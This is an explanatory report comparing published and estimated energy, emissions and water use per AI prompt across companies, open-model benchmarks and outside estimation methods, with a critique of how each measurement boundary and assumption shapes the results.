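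Supporters of market-based accounting argue that it rewards companies for financing clean power. Google says it signed contracts for more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025, and a location-based figure would give it no direct credit for them. But the market-based method can make electricity look cleaner than the power the machines actually used. Alphabet buys enough renewable electricity to match 100% of its annual use, yet ESG Dive puts Google's share of carbon-free energy at about 66%. The two figures differ because an annual total lets surplus solar power bought at noon offset fossil power used at night.

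In 2025, Google began using certificates that match purchases to consumption hour by hour. This is in line with a proposed change to the Protocol, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Even with hourly matching, two buyers outside Europe may count the same clean power, because there are no comprehensive figures there for the electricity left on the grid after other companies have claimed the clean part. Alphabet acknowledges this lack of figures in the schedules that Ernst & Young reviewed.

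Google's water figure, 0.26 millilitres per prompt, covers only water used at the data centres. Generating the prompt's 0.24 Wh of electricity would consume another 0.3 to 0.7 millilitres, at the rates the Allen Institute reported for power stations supplying its Texas and Iowa sites.

### OpenAI, Mistral and the search for newer figures

Two months before Google published its figure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave one for ChatGPT in a blog post. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that the average query uses about 0.34 Wh and 0.000085 gallons of water. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomes the disclosure but objects that Altman didn't explain whether "average" meant the mean or the median, which models and requests the figure covered, or whether it included idle machines and cooling. Without those details, the figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT is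 more or less efficient than Gemini.

Mistral carried out a life cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environmental agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives results for a 400-token answer, so readers know how much text the figures cover, but it doesn't give the energy used.

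| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | "Average" query | 400-token answer |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not published |
| Emissions | 0.03 g, market-based | Not published | 1.14 g, location-based |
| Water | 0.26 mL, on site | 0.32 mL, boundary unknown | 45 mL, life cycle |

Mistral's emissions are 38 times Google's in this table, but only about 12 times if both use the location-based method. The remaining difference reflects the models, the length of the answers, the efficiency of the service, the local grids and a wider boundary for manufacturing. Mistral calls its study a first approximation because it had no reliable data on how graphics chips are made. Timing also affects the comparison, since Google's claim of a 44-fold fall in emissions implies that its own median prompt emitted about 1.4 grams in May 2024, more than Mistral's figure.

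Readers also cannot calculate the missing energy figure from the emissions. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at the 2025 world average of 435 grams per kWh, the answer would have used 2.6 Wh. At 50 grams per kWh, it would have used 23 Wh. Both estimates would be too high, because some of the emissions came from making the hardware.

None of the three companies seems to have published a newer figure in 2026. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026), from May, lists only the Google and Mistral studies as footprint reports by model developers. On its 2026 sustainability page, Google still uses the result from May 2025 and warns that energy per prompt will change as models and user behaviour change. Willison (2026) complained in February that the major laboratories still refused to fully quantify their energy use. Garland and Heneghan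 cite a median of 0.31 Wh from Microsoft's researchers, but that is a modelled estimate of large-scale inference, not a measurement of Microsoft's own assistant.

### Bringing published figures to one boundary

Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy used for AI tasks from 13 sources. For each one, the database records the task and whether the estimate includes accelerators, the host, idle machines, facility overhead and hardware manufacture. Bahi then converts the estimates to a common boundary, which covers the accelerators, the host and the facility overhead:

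- An estimate that counts accelerators but not the host is multiplied by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its accelerator component.
- An estimate that counts the host but not the facility overhead is multiplied by 1.13, the median of four PUE values from the sources.
- All other estimates stay as they are, including those with no stated boundary.

Only 22 of the 132 estimates with an energy value need a conversion, three by the larger factor and 19 by the smaller. As a test, multiplying Google's narrow figure of 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, which equals the sum of all four components at Google's most efficient data centres. The factor therefore corrects well for the narrow boundary, but it can't correct for those sites being busier than average, and the result is still 28% below Google's other figure of 0.24 Wh.

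The factor of 1.72 doesn't quite fit the database's common boundary because it includes Google's idle machines, which that boundary leaves out. Without them, the factor would be about 1.57. The difference has little effect on the results, since the factor applies to only three estimates.

For each task, Bahi selects a set of comparable estimates and takes their median as the reference value.

| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates in the set |
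|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

The value for a chat answer has the best support. Five estimates for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large commercial service, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. They include Google's measurement, OpenAI's statement and modelled estimates from three groups. Their agreement makes 3 Wh implausible for a short answer from a recent default model. The estimates may not share a boundary, because OpenAI's is unknown. They also apply to typical answers rather than the mean of all requests.

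The evidence for the reasoning value is much weaker. *How Hungry Is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) models the energy use of commercial services from their speed and assumed hardware. It supplies 91 of the database's 134 estimates, three of the seven behind the chat value, and nine of the ten behind the reasoning value. If it assumes the wrong hardware or utilisation for reasoning models, taking the median won't remove the error. The claim that a reasoning answer uses 14 times as much energy as a short chat answer therefore depends largely on one method.

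The value for a coding agent comes from a single estimate based on a user's own logs. An agent rereads a growing body of text each time it calls the model, and software can cache earlier results to avoid reprocessing all of it. No provider discloses the energy used to read from this cache. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather assumed it was between 1% and 25% of the energy used to process new text. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he estimated that a median session with the coding agent Claude Code used about 600 Wh, with a range of 250 to 1,200 Wh. TokWatt's other source for coding agents gives 41 Wh per session.

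Even at the low end of the range, 60 Wh, one agent task uses as much energy as 250 of Google's median prompts. Bahi's example of a day's use includes 20 short chat answers, three reasoning answers, a long document, two images and one agent task. The agent task accounts for 85% of the energy. No company has published a measurement for such a task on its own service.

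## AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY: testing models on fixed hardware

Anyone with suitable chips can run an open model and measure its energy use, which outsiders can't do with Gemini or ChatGPT. In a controlled test, every model answers the same set of prompts for a chosen task, on the same type of chip with the same software and settings. The tester measures the total energy and divides it by the number of prompts to get the energy per answer. In one test, Meta's Llama 3 8B used 17.33 Wh to answer 1,000 prompts, or 0.017 Wh per answer.

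AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY, a University of Michigan project, both publish energy results for many models on fixed hardware, but they load the chips differently. AI Energy Score gives a model one request at a time, while ML.ENERGY keeps the chips as busy as they would be in a popular service. This difference can change which of two models uses less energy.

### Task-specific and general-purpose models

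*Power Hungry Processing* (2024), by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, was the forerunner of AI Energy Score. The researchers measured energy use on ten tasks and compared single-task models with general-purpose ones. Bahi lists results from the paper with 13% added for data-centre overhead.

| Task | Energy per use (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Classifying a text | 0.0023 |
| Classifying an image | 0.0079 |
| Detecting objects in an image | 0.043 |
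| Writing ten tokens of text | 0.053 |
| Summarising a text | 0.055 |
| Captioning an image | 0.071 |

Without the added overhead, classifying a text took about 0.002 Wh and writing just ten tokens took about 0.047 Wh, 23 times as much.

AI Energy Score's later results help explain why general-purpose models use more energy than specialised ones. BERT-large, fine-tuned to find answers in a passage, used 1.05 Wh per 1,000 questions. T5-small, a general-purpose model, used 20.64 Wh, although it has less than a fifth of the parameters. BERT marks the position of the answer in a single pass, whereas T5 runs again for every token it writes. In text classification, the largest T5 used almost 130 times as much energy as the most efficient specialised model. A company that only needs to sort reviews into positive and negative can save most of the energy by using a specialised model, if one is accurate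 enough.

Luccioni was working on a rating system for users by June 2024, when she discussed it in TWIML AI's *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models with Sasha Luccioni* (2024).

### How AI Energy Score rates models

Luccioni of the model-sharing company Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce lead the project. It published its first ratings in February 2025, covering 166 models, according to Hugging Face.

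For each of ten tasks, AI Energy Score takes 1,000 prompts or images in equal numbers from three public datasets. The text-generation prompts average 369 tokens. Each model processes its inputs one at a time on H100 GPUs, and the project repeats the test ten times and averages the results. Text-generation models run with 16 bits per parameter and all others with 32. The software also records the energy used by the CPU and memory, but the rating counts only the GPU's energy, to reduce the effect of differences between machines.

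The project sorts text-generation models into three classes based on whether they need a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, one H100 with 80 GB, or several H100s. The first two classes have stated upper limits of 20 and 66 billion parameters, about twice what fits in memory at 16 bits. Twenty billion parameters at 2 bytes each take up 40 GB, so some models in the smallest class may not run on a 24 GB card.

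The project then gives each model one to five stars. It divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands, and models in the lowest band get five stars. A single very inefficient model can therefore push nearly all the others into the five-star band. In text classification, ten of the 13 models have five stars, although one of the ten uses 19 times as much energy as another. If the project removed the largest T5 from the list, T5-base would drop from five stars to four and T5-large from four to two.

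Stars from different dates aren't comparable either. In the December 2025 results, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus has five stars at 18.42 Wh per 1,000 prompts, while Google's Gemma 2 2B, tested in February, has two stars at 18.64 Wh. The project's policy is to recalculate all stars at every update, but the older models seem to have kept their original ones. Watt-hours are therefore a better basis for comparing models.

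Measured energy use can depend more on the test set-up than on the model. The 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 used 56 Wh per 1,000 prompts, while Llama 3 70B used 1,720 Wh, 31 times as much for about twice the parameters. At 16 bits, the Llama model is too large for one H100, and the way the software spread it over several chips probably caused most of the difference. In the project's later reasoning test, a 70-billion-parameter model used only 1.6 times as much energy as one with 32 billion.

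### The results for reasoning models

The December 2025 update added a reasoning task. Five small models have results for both this task and ordinary text generation.

| Model | Text generation (Wh per 1,000 prompts) | Reasoning (Wh per 1,000 prompts) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.8 | 547 | 46 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 4.2 | 1,479 | 352 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.4 | 12,791 | 697 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base version | 34.4 | 11,811 | 343 |
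| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.4 | 9,462 | 514 |

These ratios overstate how much extra energy reasoning uses, because the ordinary answers were very short. Llama 3 8B used about 62 joules per answer (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules). When a chip handles one request at a time, it has to read all 16 GB of the model's parameters from memory for each token, which takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds. At a modest 200 watts, that is about 1 joule per token, so the answers can't have averaged more than about 60 tokens, whereas a normal chat answer has several hundred.

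The Gemma result also suggests that output length affects energy use more than reasoning itself does. The base version has not been trained to answer questions or reason step by step, yet it used 343 times as much energy on the reasoning task. It probably kept generating text until it reached a limit.

News reports gave smaller but conflicting ratios. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported that reasoning models used 100 times more power on average than models without reasoning or with it switched off. A nearly identical article in Fortune (2025), dated a day later, gave the figure as 30 times, presumably after a correction.

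Comparing reasoning settings of one model on the same task shows the effect of longer reasoning more clearly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used 1.1 Wh per prompt at its low setting, 4.1 Wh at medium and 5.5 Wh at high. The larger gpt-oss-120b used 5.3 Wh at low and 8.5 Wh at high. The small model at its high setting therefore used slightly more energy than the large model at its low setting.

### How ML.ENERGY imitates a busy service

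A commercial service usually processes several requests together, which is called batching. The number of requests in a batch is the batch size. To generate a token, the chip has to load the model's parameters from memory, and batching lets it use each load for many requests.

In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise AI Energy Score for fixing the batch size at 1, although they accept that the two projects have different purposes. AI Energy Score uses a uniform batch size to make models easier to compare. In a post about its GPT-OSS tests, Hugging Face acknowledged that batching and quantisation could make the models more efficient in practice.

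ML.ENERGY uses vLLM, a program that companies use to run language models for customers. The software starts new requests as old ones finish, so it isn't obvious how much energy belongs to each. The researchers submit all the prompts at once and wait until the batch is full. From then until the queue runs low, the server is in a steady state that resembles a busy service. They then calculate

energy per answer = (energy in steady state / tokens written in steady state) × average tokens per answer.

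They report energy for a whole answer because a per-token figure would not reflect differences in how much models write. For example, Mistral Large's answers were on average 36% longer than Mixtral 8x7B's for the same prompts.

The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced the third version of the leaderboard in February 2026, with newer models, a reasoning task and NVIDIA's B200 chip. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse 46 models in 1,858 configurations. Their results for Qwen 3 32B, which can answer with or without reasoning, were measured on one B200 and show how answer length and batch size together affect energy use.

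| | Conversation, reasoning off | Science problems, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Average answer (tokens) | 627 | 7,035 |
| Energy per token (joules) | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Energy per answer (joules) | 95 | 2,192 |

A reasoning answer uses 23 times as much energy because it is 11 times as long and each token takes twice as much energy. Each token takes more energy because long answers leave room for fewer requests in the batch, as the chip's memory has to hold data for every token of every unfinished answer. The average across all the models tested is 25 times as much energy per answer. These ratios are better evidence of how much energy reasoning adds than AI Energy Score's ratios of several hundred, because the ordinary answers are of realistic length, although the prompts differ too.

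### What changes the energy, and the ranking

Increasing the batch size can cut energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its original level. It can also change which of two models uses less energy. In the 2025 tests, Microsoft's Phi-3 Small had nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini but used less energy per answer at large batch sizes. Mini needs three times as much memory for each conversation's stored data, so it reaches its maximum batch size much sooner. A test at batch size 1 would favour Mini, which is the wrong choice for a busy service on that chip.

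The two projects also got opposite results when comparing a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with dense models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. In AI Energy Score's reasoning test, it needed 2.3 times as much energy as a dense 32-billion-parameter model. In the ML.ENERGY tests, the dense Qwen 3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen3-30B-A3B. The projects used different dense models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B may have written longer answers in the first test. The software may also matter, since AI Energy Score runs models with a general-purpose library and ML.ENERGY uses vLLM.

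Using fewer bits per number doesn't always save energy either. Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models.

| Batch size | Cases where 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy with 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

An 8-bit model does extra work to convert numbers between formats. With small batches, this conversion uses more energy than the 8-bit arithmetic saves, because the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle anyway. One large coding model, left out of the table, used more energy at 8 bits at every batch size because of a limitation in the version of vLLM used for the tests. A software update can change a model's watt-hours, although AI Energy Score describes them as constant as long as the hardware, model and task stay the same.

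The type and number of chips also affect energy use. With equal limits on response time, the B200 used less energy than the older H100 in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The exceptions included cases with tight time limits. When each token had to appear within 50 milliseconds, one Qwen model used 53% less energy on two H100s than on one B200.

Adding a chip usually raises energy use because the chips have to exchange data, but it can lower energy use when memory limits the batch size. One H100 running gpt-oss-120b has room for a batch of only 64 requests. Adding a second H100 raises the limit to 2,048 and cuts the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%. One B200 already has enough memory for large batches, so adding another only increases energy use.

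The operator also has to choose between speed and energy. Chung and colleagues found that running Llama 3.1 8B at 77 milliseconds per token used 44% less energy per answer than the fastest setting. That is still about 13 tokens a second, faster than most people read, so chatbot users would lose little.

Model size predicts energy use even less reliably for image and video generation. An image generator with 1.5 billion parameters used more energy per picture than one with 8.1 billion, mainly because it refined each picture in 50 steps instead of 28. Generating a video took between 7 and 322 Wh, depending largely on its resolution and number of frames.

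### Meters and their errors

Both projects rely on power sensors built into the GPU. AI Energy Score uses CodeCarbon, a program that reads these sensors through NVIDIA's monitoring tool and also tracks the processor and memory. ML.ENERGY uses its own library, Zeus, which can measure the energy used by a particular piece of code. Because both programs depend on the same sensors, they could agree on a wrong reading. A meter between the machine and its power supply would provide an independent check.

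A power sensor takes readings at intervals, and software estimates the power draw between them. This works well when a job is long and its power draw is steady, but a short burst can fall between two readings. The smallest model on AI Energy Score's list used 0.06 Wh for 1,000 questions. An H100 draws around 100 watts even when idle, so the whole test can't have lasted much more than two seconds, which limited the number of readings. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 4,790 Wh, which takes nearly seven hours even at the chip's maximum power. Sampling errors matter much less in a run of that length. Repeating a short test ten times reduces random errors but not a consistent error in the sensor.

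Chips leak more current as they warm up, so a test that starts just after another can show higher power for the same work. In March 2026, The ML.ENERGY Newsletter warned that short jobs and back-to-back runs are harder to measure accurately than they seem. Testers can reduce the error by warming up the chip first and measuring for longer.

Even so, a sensor reading is usually much better than an estimate from the chip's rated power. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* shows that estimates from rated power are nearly always too high, by a factor of 4.1 in the worst case. Generating text leaves the chip waiting for data from memory, so the chip draws far less than its maximum power. Image generation does more arithmetic for each byte loaded, so the chip draws close to its rated power. Estimates from rated power therefore distort both the totals and the comparisons between text and image models.

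MLPerf Power, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a wider measurement boundary and covers machines ranging from tiny sensors to data centres. According to MLCommons (2025), participants must account for the whole system, including processors, memory, storage, network connections and cooling. They run standard workloads, use a physical power analyser where feasible and report performance along with power, and the industry audits the results.

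This gives a more complete energy figure, but only people with physical access to a machine can attach an analyser. The benchmark also includes only a few models for each task, sometimes just one, so it is more useful for choosing a machine to run a known model than for choosing a model.

The 1,841 results submitted by early 2025 also show that higher accuracy can require more energy. In earlier rounds, companies gave up as much as half of their energy efficiency to raise accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. Quantisation and similar methods have since reduced that loss. In training, adding chips shortened the run but increased the total energy used, because the chips spent more time communicating and less time computing.

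Much research on efficient models doesn't measure energy. For a systematic review, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) selected 123 studies from 5,047 search results. They had to add a rule excluding papers that claimed better efficiency without quantifying energy use. In a trial on 100 papers, the reviewers often disagreed about which to include, partly because some papers reported only speed or general efficiency. Their agreement score was 0.378, where 1 is perfect agreement, and rose to 0.825 after they clarified the rules.

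The reviewers found that even the studies they selected did not consistently evaluate how saving energy affects speed and accuracy, so readers often can't tell whether a method that saves energy also makes the answers slower or worse. None of the nine earlier surveys the reviewers compared explicitly covered the tools and metrics used to measure energy.

### What a rating can support

A controlled test works well for comparing open models on one task if the user's conditions resemble those of the test. AI Energy Score suits someone who runs a model alone on one chip and sends it occasional requests, while ML.ENERGY better suits a service with many simultaneous users. ML.ENERGY's figures are a best case, though, because they leave out a real service's quiet hours and spare machines, which Google's production figure for Gemini includes.

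Neither rating measures answer quality. In AI Energy Score's reasoning test, Qwen3-235B-A22B used 301 Wh per 1,000 prompts, while the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B used 11,130 Wh, 37 times as much. The larger model probably wrote far less, but the leaderboard doesn't report the length or accuracy of the answers. A model that stopped after one sentence would get an excellent energy rating even if it hadn't answered the question. AI Energy Score advises users to consider accuracy and speed as well, and any official label, such as a possible EU one, would have to address the same problem.

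The published figures are also a poor basis for predicting an electricity bill. Suppose a company expects to send a million reasoning requests a month to a model with 32 billion parameters. AI Energy Score's result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B implies 4,790 kWh a month, which would cost $479 at $0.10 per kWh. ML.ENERGY's result for Qwen 3 32B implies 609 kWh, which would cost $61. Neither result is wrong, because the models, prompts, chips and batch sizes all differ. Both also leave out the energy used by the rest of the server and the building, which would add roughly 70% if the company's system resembled Google's.

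Customers of closed services can't use these ratings. AI Energy Score lets developers test private models themselves and upload the records, but its December 2025 results include none of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The project also offers sample contract terms that would let a buyer penalise a supplier whose model differs materially from its disclosed score. But the score covers only a model's energy use on one kind of chip at batch size 1, so a supplier could meet such a term and still run the service inefficiently.

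A company that runs its own models can get a more relevant figure by repeating the test itself. According to the University of Michigan (2026), companies can download the ML.ENERGY software and measure private models on their own hardware. They can also enter their own prompts and a limit on response time, and the software recommends the setting that uses the least energy within that limit.

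## CLEER and other outside estimates for closed models

Customers can time responses from Claude or ChatGPT, even though they can't measure how much electricity the servers use. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines the two most important speed measurements, the wait for the first token and the output speed in tokens per second. Many outside estimates of a closed model's energy use start from such measurements.

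A timing describes one user's request, while a server usually answers many requests at once. In joules, the energy per output token is roughly

PUE · P / (s · B)

where P is the server's power in watts, s the speed each user sees in tokens per second, and B the number of requests the server is answering at the same time. Outsiders can measure s, but companies keep P and B secret, along with the size of the model and the number of chips it runs on. Each method fills in the missing numbers differently.

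### How CLEER works

Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, who lead AI Energy Score, also founded an advisory company called Sustainable AI Group. In September 2026 it released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which has four steps:

1. The group measures open models on known hardware. It tested more than 20 models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs that produced or read more than 425 million tokens. The runs varied the chips, the batch size, the serving set-up and the way the software split a model across chips.
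2. It matches each closed model to the open models that perform most like it. In practice this means similar speed, according to Saporiti (2026), in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*.
3. It reads the closed model's energy per token off the power curves measured for those open models.
4. It expresses the result as a range rather than one number.

The varied batch sizes make these tests a better guide to commercial services than AI Energy Score's.

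Gemini requires a different method because Google runs it on TPUs, and outsiders have no tool for measuring the energy TPUs use. The group starts from the accelerator energy in Google's 2025 study of Gemini prompts. It scales that figure using Gemini's observed performance, published data on TPU power and assumptions about how Google deploys the models. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, gives the range. The starting figure is also uncertain because Google didn't name the model that answered its median prompt.

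Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* converts energy per token into energy for light, typical and heavy sessions of chat or agent use, based on public records of real sessions. It assumes the same number of tokens for every model, which makes energy per token easy to compare but hides differences in how many tokens models generate.

The dashboard covers accelerators, host servers, idle capacity, cooling, power distribution and the emissions from making the hardware and building the data centre. By default, it assumes a PUE of 1.45, as a US average, and electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh. Each kilowatt-hour of computing then causes 928 grams of emissions. With Google's average PUE of 1.09 and its 2024 location-based intensity of 345 grams, the same computing would cause 376 grams. Users can change both settings, but the defaults may more than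 double the estimate for a service that runs like Google's.

### What CLEER finds for current models

Estimated energy use for the same task varies more than 30-fold between models. The most capable tiers, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, use nearly four times as much energy on average as light ones such as Haiku and Terra. With the same model, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agent session uses more than 100 times as much. The decision to use an agent can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

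Saporiti charted the published data and found that Anthropic's models had the highest estimated energy use and emissions, with a marked gap between Claude Opus 5 and the more powerful Claude Fable 5. In early October the data didn't yet include GPT-6 or Gemini 4 Argon, the newest models from Anthropic's two main rivals.

The group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This is compatible with Google's claim that its median prompt became 33 times more efficient in a year, because Google's figure covers a changing mix of models on one service, while CLEER compares different models on an equal number of tokens.

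In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use. Scope3, which calculates the emissions of AI requests, infers undisclosed model sizes from prices, so its rankings will sometimes differ from those based on these energy estimates. Without measurements of the closed models, nobody can tell which ranking is right.

The launch statement gives all these ratios without ranges, although the estimates behind them are ranges. Errors in those estimates could explain a small difference between two models of the same tier, but probably not a 30-fold difference.

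Sustainable AI Group also offers companies emission factors for each model, which they can multiply by their own token counts to calculate their emissions. Because companies use their records of each model's actual output, they don't have to assume that every model produces the same number of tokens. The group developed the approach with companies including Etsy, Hg and Sovos, and plans to supply the factors through an automatic feed.

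### Estimating energy from response speed

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy use of 30 models without running any tests on the chips. In watt-hours, their formula for one request is

E = (T/s + t) · p · PUE / 3600

where T is the number of output tokens, s the output speed, t the wait for the first token in seconds, and p the request's share of the server's power in watts. The speeds and waits come from Artificial Analysis. The researchers had to assume the rest.

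The researchers assigned each model a number of chips based on its size. For closed models, they relied mostly on the name and observed performance, assigning eight chips to flagships such as GPT-4o, four to "mini" models and two to GPT-4.1 nano. They also assumed that eight requests share the chips at once, because most services start answering within a second and earlier studies had linked such short waits to batches of 4 to 16 requests.

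With these assumptions, a short GPT-4o request (100 tokens in, 300 out) uses 0.42 Wh. A request with 10,000 input tokens uses 0.45 Wh on GPT-4.1 nano and 39 Wh on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Batch size has a large effect on all of these estimates. For GPT-4o, raising it from 4 requests to 8 cut the estimate by about 45%, and going from 8 to 16 cut it by another 43%. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of about three across the range of batch sizes the researchers considered realistic.

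### Modelling a busy server

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, did not need the unknown batch size because they started from the output of the whole server. They used NVIDIA's published benchmarks for five open models on fully loaded H100 servers, which give the total tokens per second across all users (s · B in the formula above). They drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE. Power centred on 70% of the server's maximum, and PUE mostly lay between 1.05 and 1.40, below CLEER's default.

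For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, median energy use was 0.31 Wh per request, and half the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Long reasoning answers, with a median of 5,000 tokens instead of 300, used a median of 3.91 Wh. The researchers treat these models as stand-ins for closed ones such as GPT-4o. They conclude that estimates based on poorly loaded servers are 4 to 20 times too high.

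All eight researchers work for Microsoft, which sells this kind of computing and benefits from the conclusion. But the data are public, and ML.ENERGY's measurements of the same open models are mostly even lower, partly because they count only the chips. A more serious limitation is that the estimation model assumes servers are nearly always full. Its main analysis also fixes the input at 500 tokens, so it doesn't suit coding agents, which reread very long texts.

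### GPT-4o by three methods

GPT-4o, OpenAI's default model in early 2025, is the closed model with the most outside estimates. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts a typical request at about 0.3 Wh. The estimate starts from a guess that the model has about 200 billion parameters and arrives at one second of work on one H100 per request. The chip and its share of the server and building draw 1,500 watts at full load, so one second at 70% load uses 0.29 Wh.

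| | Starting point | Output tokens | Energy (Wh) | Energy per 1,000 output tokens (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jegham and colleagues | Observed speed | 300 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Benchmarks of large open models | 300 (median) | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI | Assumed model size | 500 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimates per request are similar but cover answers of different lengths, so the highest is more than twice the lowest per token. The main cause is a difference in assumed chip time. Jegham and colleagues' estimate of 0.42 Wh corresponds to about two seconds on eight chips shared by eight requests, or two chip-seconds for 300 tokens. Epoch AI assumes one chip-second for 500 tokens. If 16 requests shared the chips instead of eight, Jegham and colleagues' estimate would fall to about 0.24 Wh, or 0.8 Wh per 1,000 tokens, and most of the gap would disappear.

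The same assumption causes a much larger disagreement about Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. Jegham's group estimates that a 300-token answer uses 1.99 Wh, while Oviedo's group estimates 0.39 Wh. ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh for slightly longer answers, counting only the chips. Multiplying that by 1.72, the ratio from Google's study, gives 0.36 Wh.

The 1.99 Wh estimate implies that each user received about 30 tokens a second. At that speed, a server with eight users would produce only about 250 tokens a second. The busy server in the other calculation produces roughly 1,850, enough for about 60 users at the same speed. The commercial service may have been running with small batches, in which case the higher estimate could be right. But a service also slows down when many people share it, and then each answer uses less energy. The similar results for GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence that the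 methods agree in general.

### Why speed is ambiguous

To generate each token, the chips must read the model's active parameters from memory. An H100 reads 16 GB in about 5 milliseconds. A dense model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each, spread over four chips, can therefore generate up to about 128 tokens a second. A model with 200 billion parameters on eight chips has the same limit, because each chip still reads 25 GB. The customer sees the same speed, but with equal batches the larger model uses about twice as much energy per token.

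GPT-4o wrote 100 to 150 tokens a second, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI used speed and price to estimate GPT-4o's size, and put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion parameters by the same method. Thompson quotes Epoch AI's warning that a similar estimate for another OpenAI model "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

| Why a service may be fast | Usual effect on energy per token |
|---|---|
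| A smaller model | Lower |
| Newer chips | Lower |
| Fewer bits per parameter | Lower with large batches |
| More chips for the same model | Higher |
| Smaller batches | Higher |

Jegham's group uses a formula that multiplies time by a fixed share of power, so a faster answer always gets a lower energy estimate. But in ML.ENERGY's tests, slowing Llama 3.1 8B down cut its energy per answer. The formula would have given an increase unless the assumed batch size changed too.

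The energy estimate for GPT-4o mini depends on the reason for its slow speed. On OpenAI's service, it wrote 60% fewer tokens per second than the larger GPT-4o. Jegham and colleagues concluded that it must run on older A100 chips, and therefore uses as much energy as GPT-4o for a short request and about 18% more for a long one. But GPT-4o mini was a cheap model for heavy use, so OpenAI could also have run it on newer chips with larger batches, in which case it would have used much less energy than GPT-4o. The researchers supported their explanation with a statistical test, but the test compared energy figures they had already calculated from assumed hardware. It shows that OpenAI's and Microsoft's services differ in speed but does not establish the cause.

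The estimates for two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters show the same weakness. A short request is estimated to use 1.10 Wh on Llama 3.1 70B but 0.25 Wh on Llama 3.3 70B, although the researchers assumed the same host and type of server for both. Most of that gap must come from differences in the speed of the service.

CLEER handles the ambiguity better because its tests cover many combinations of chips and batch sizes. Several combinations can produce the same speed, and an estimate given as a range can include them all. But the group still can't see which combination a company uses. If Claude is slow partly because Anthropic runs large batches, for example, matching by speed could overstate Claude's energy use and its place in the ranking.

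### EcoLogits and guesses about size

EcoLogits is a free software package that estimates the footprint of each request a program sends to a commercial model. *EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) describes a life cycle assessment that covers electricity, cooling and hardware manufacture but leaves out training, networks and users' devices. In the package's formulas, energy per token rises in proportion to the number of active parameters and falls as the batch size grows. Haverford College uses these formulas for its own impact tracker.

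GenAI Impact's developers have to guess the number of parameters in closed models, and the organisation publishes the guesses in a spreadsheet. In *Incorrect parameter counts*, a user, cleophas-dlg, questioned the sizes listed for two Claude models. A developer explained that the team had based such figures on a leaked description of GPT-4, which they scaled using differences in price. Haverford's tracker uses a figure of 900 billion parameters for ChatGPT, 4.5 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o. The two figures may refer to different models, but OpenAI has confirmed neither.

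RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* reports that the tool's developers added minimum and maximum values to its online calculator in 2025. They justify their method by the linear relationship between parameters and energy per token in open models. ML.ENERGY found exceptions, such as a larger Phi-3 model that used less energy than a smaller one at large batch sizes. Outsiders made a similar error in their 2019 estimate for the Evolved Transformer by assuming a larger model than Google had used.

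### Checks against company figures

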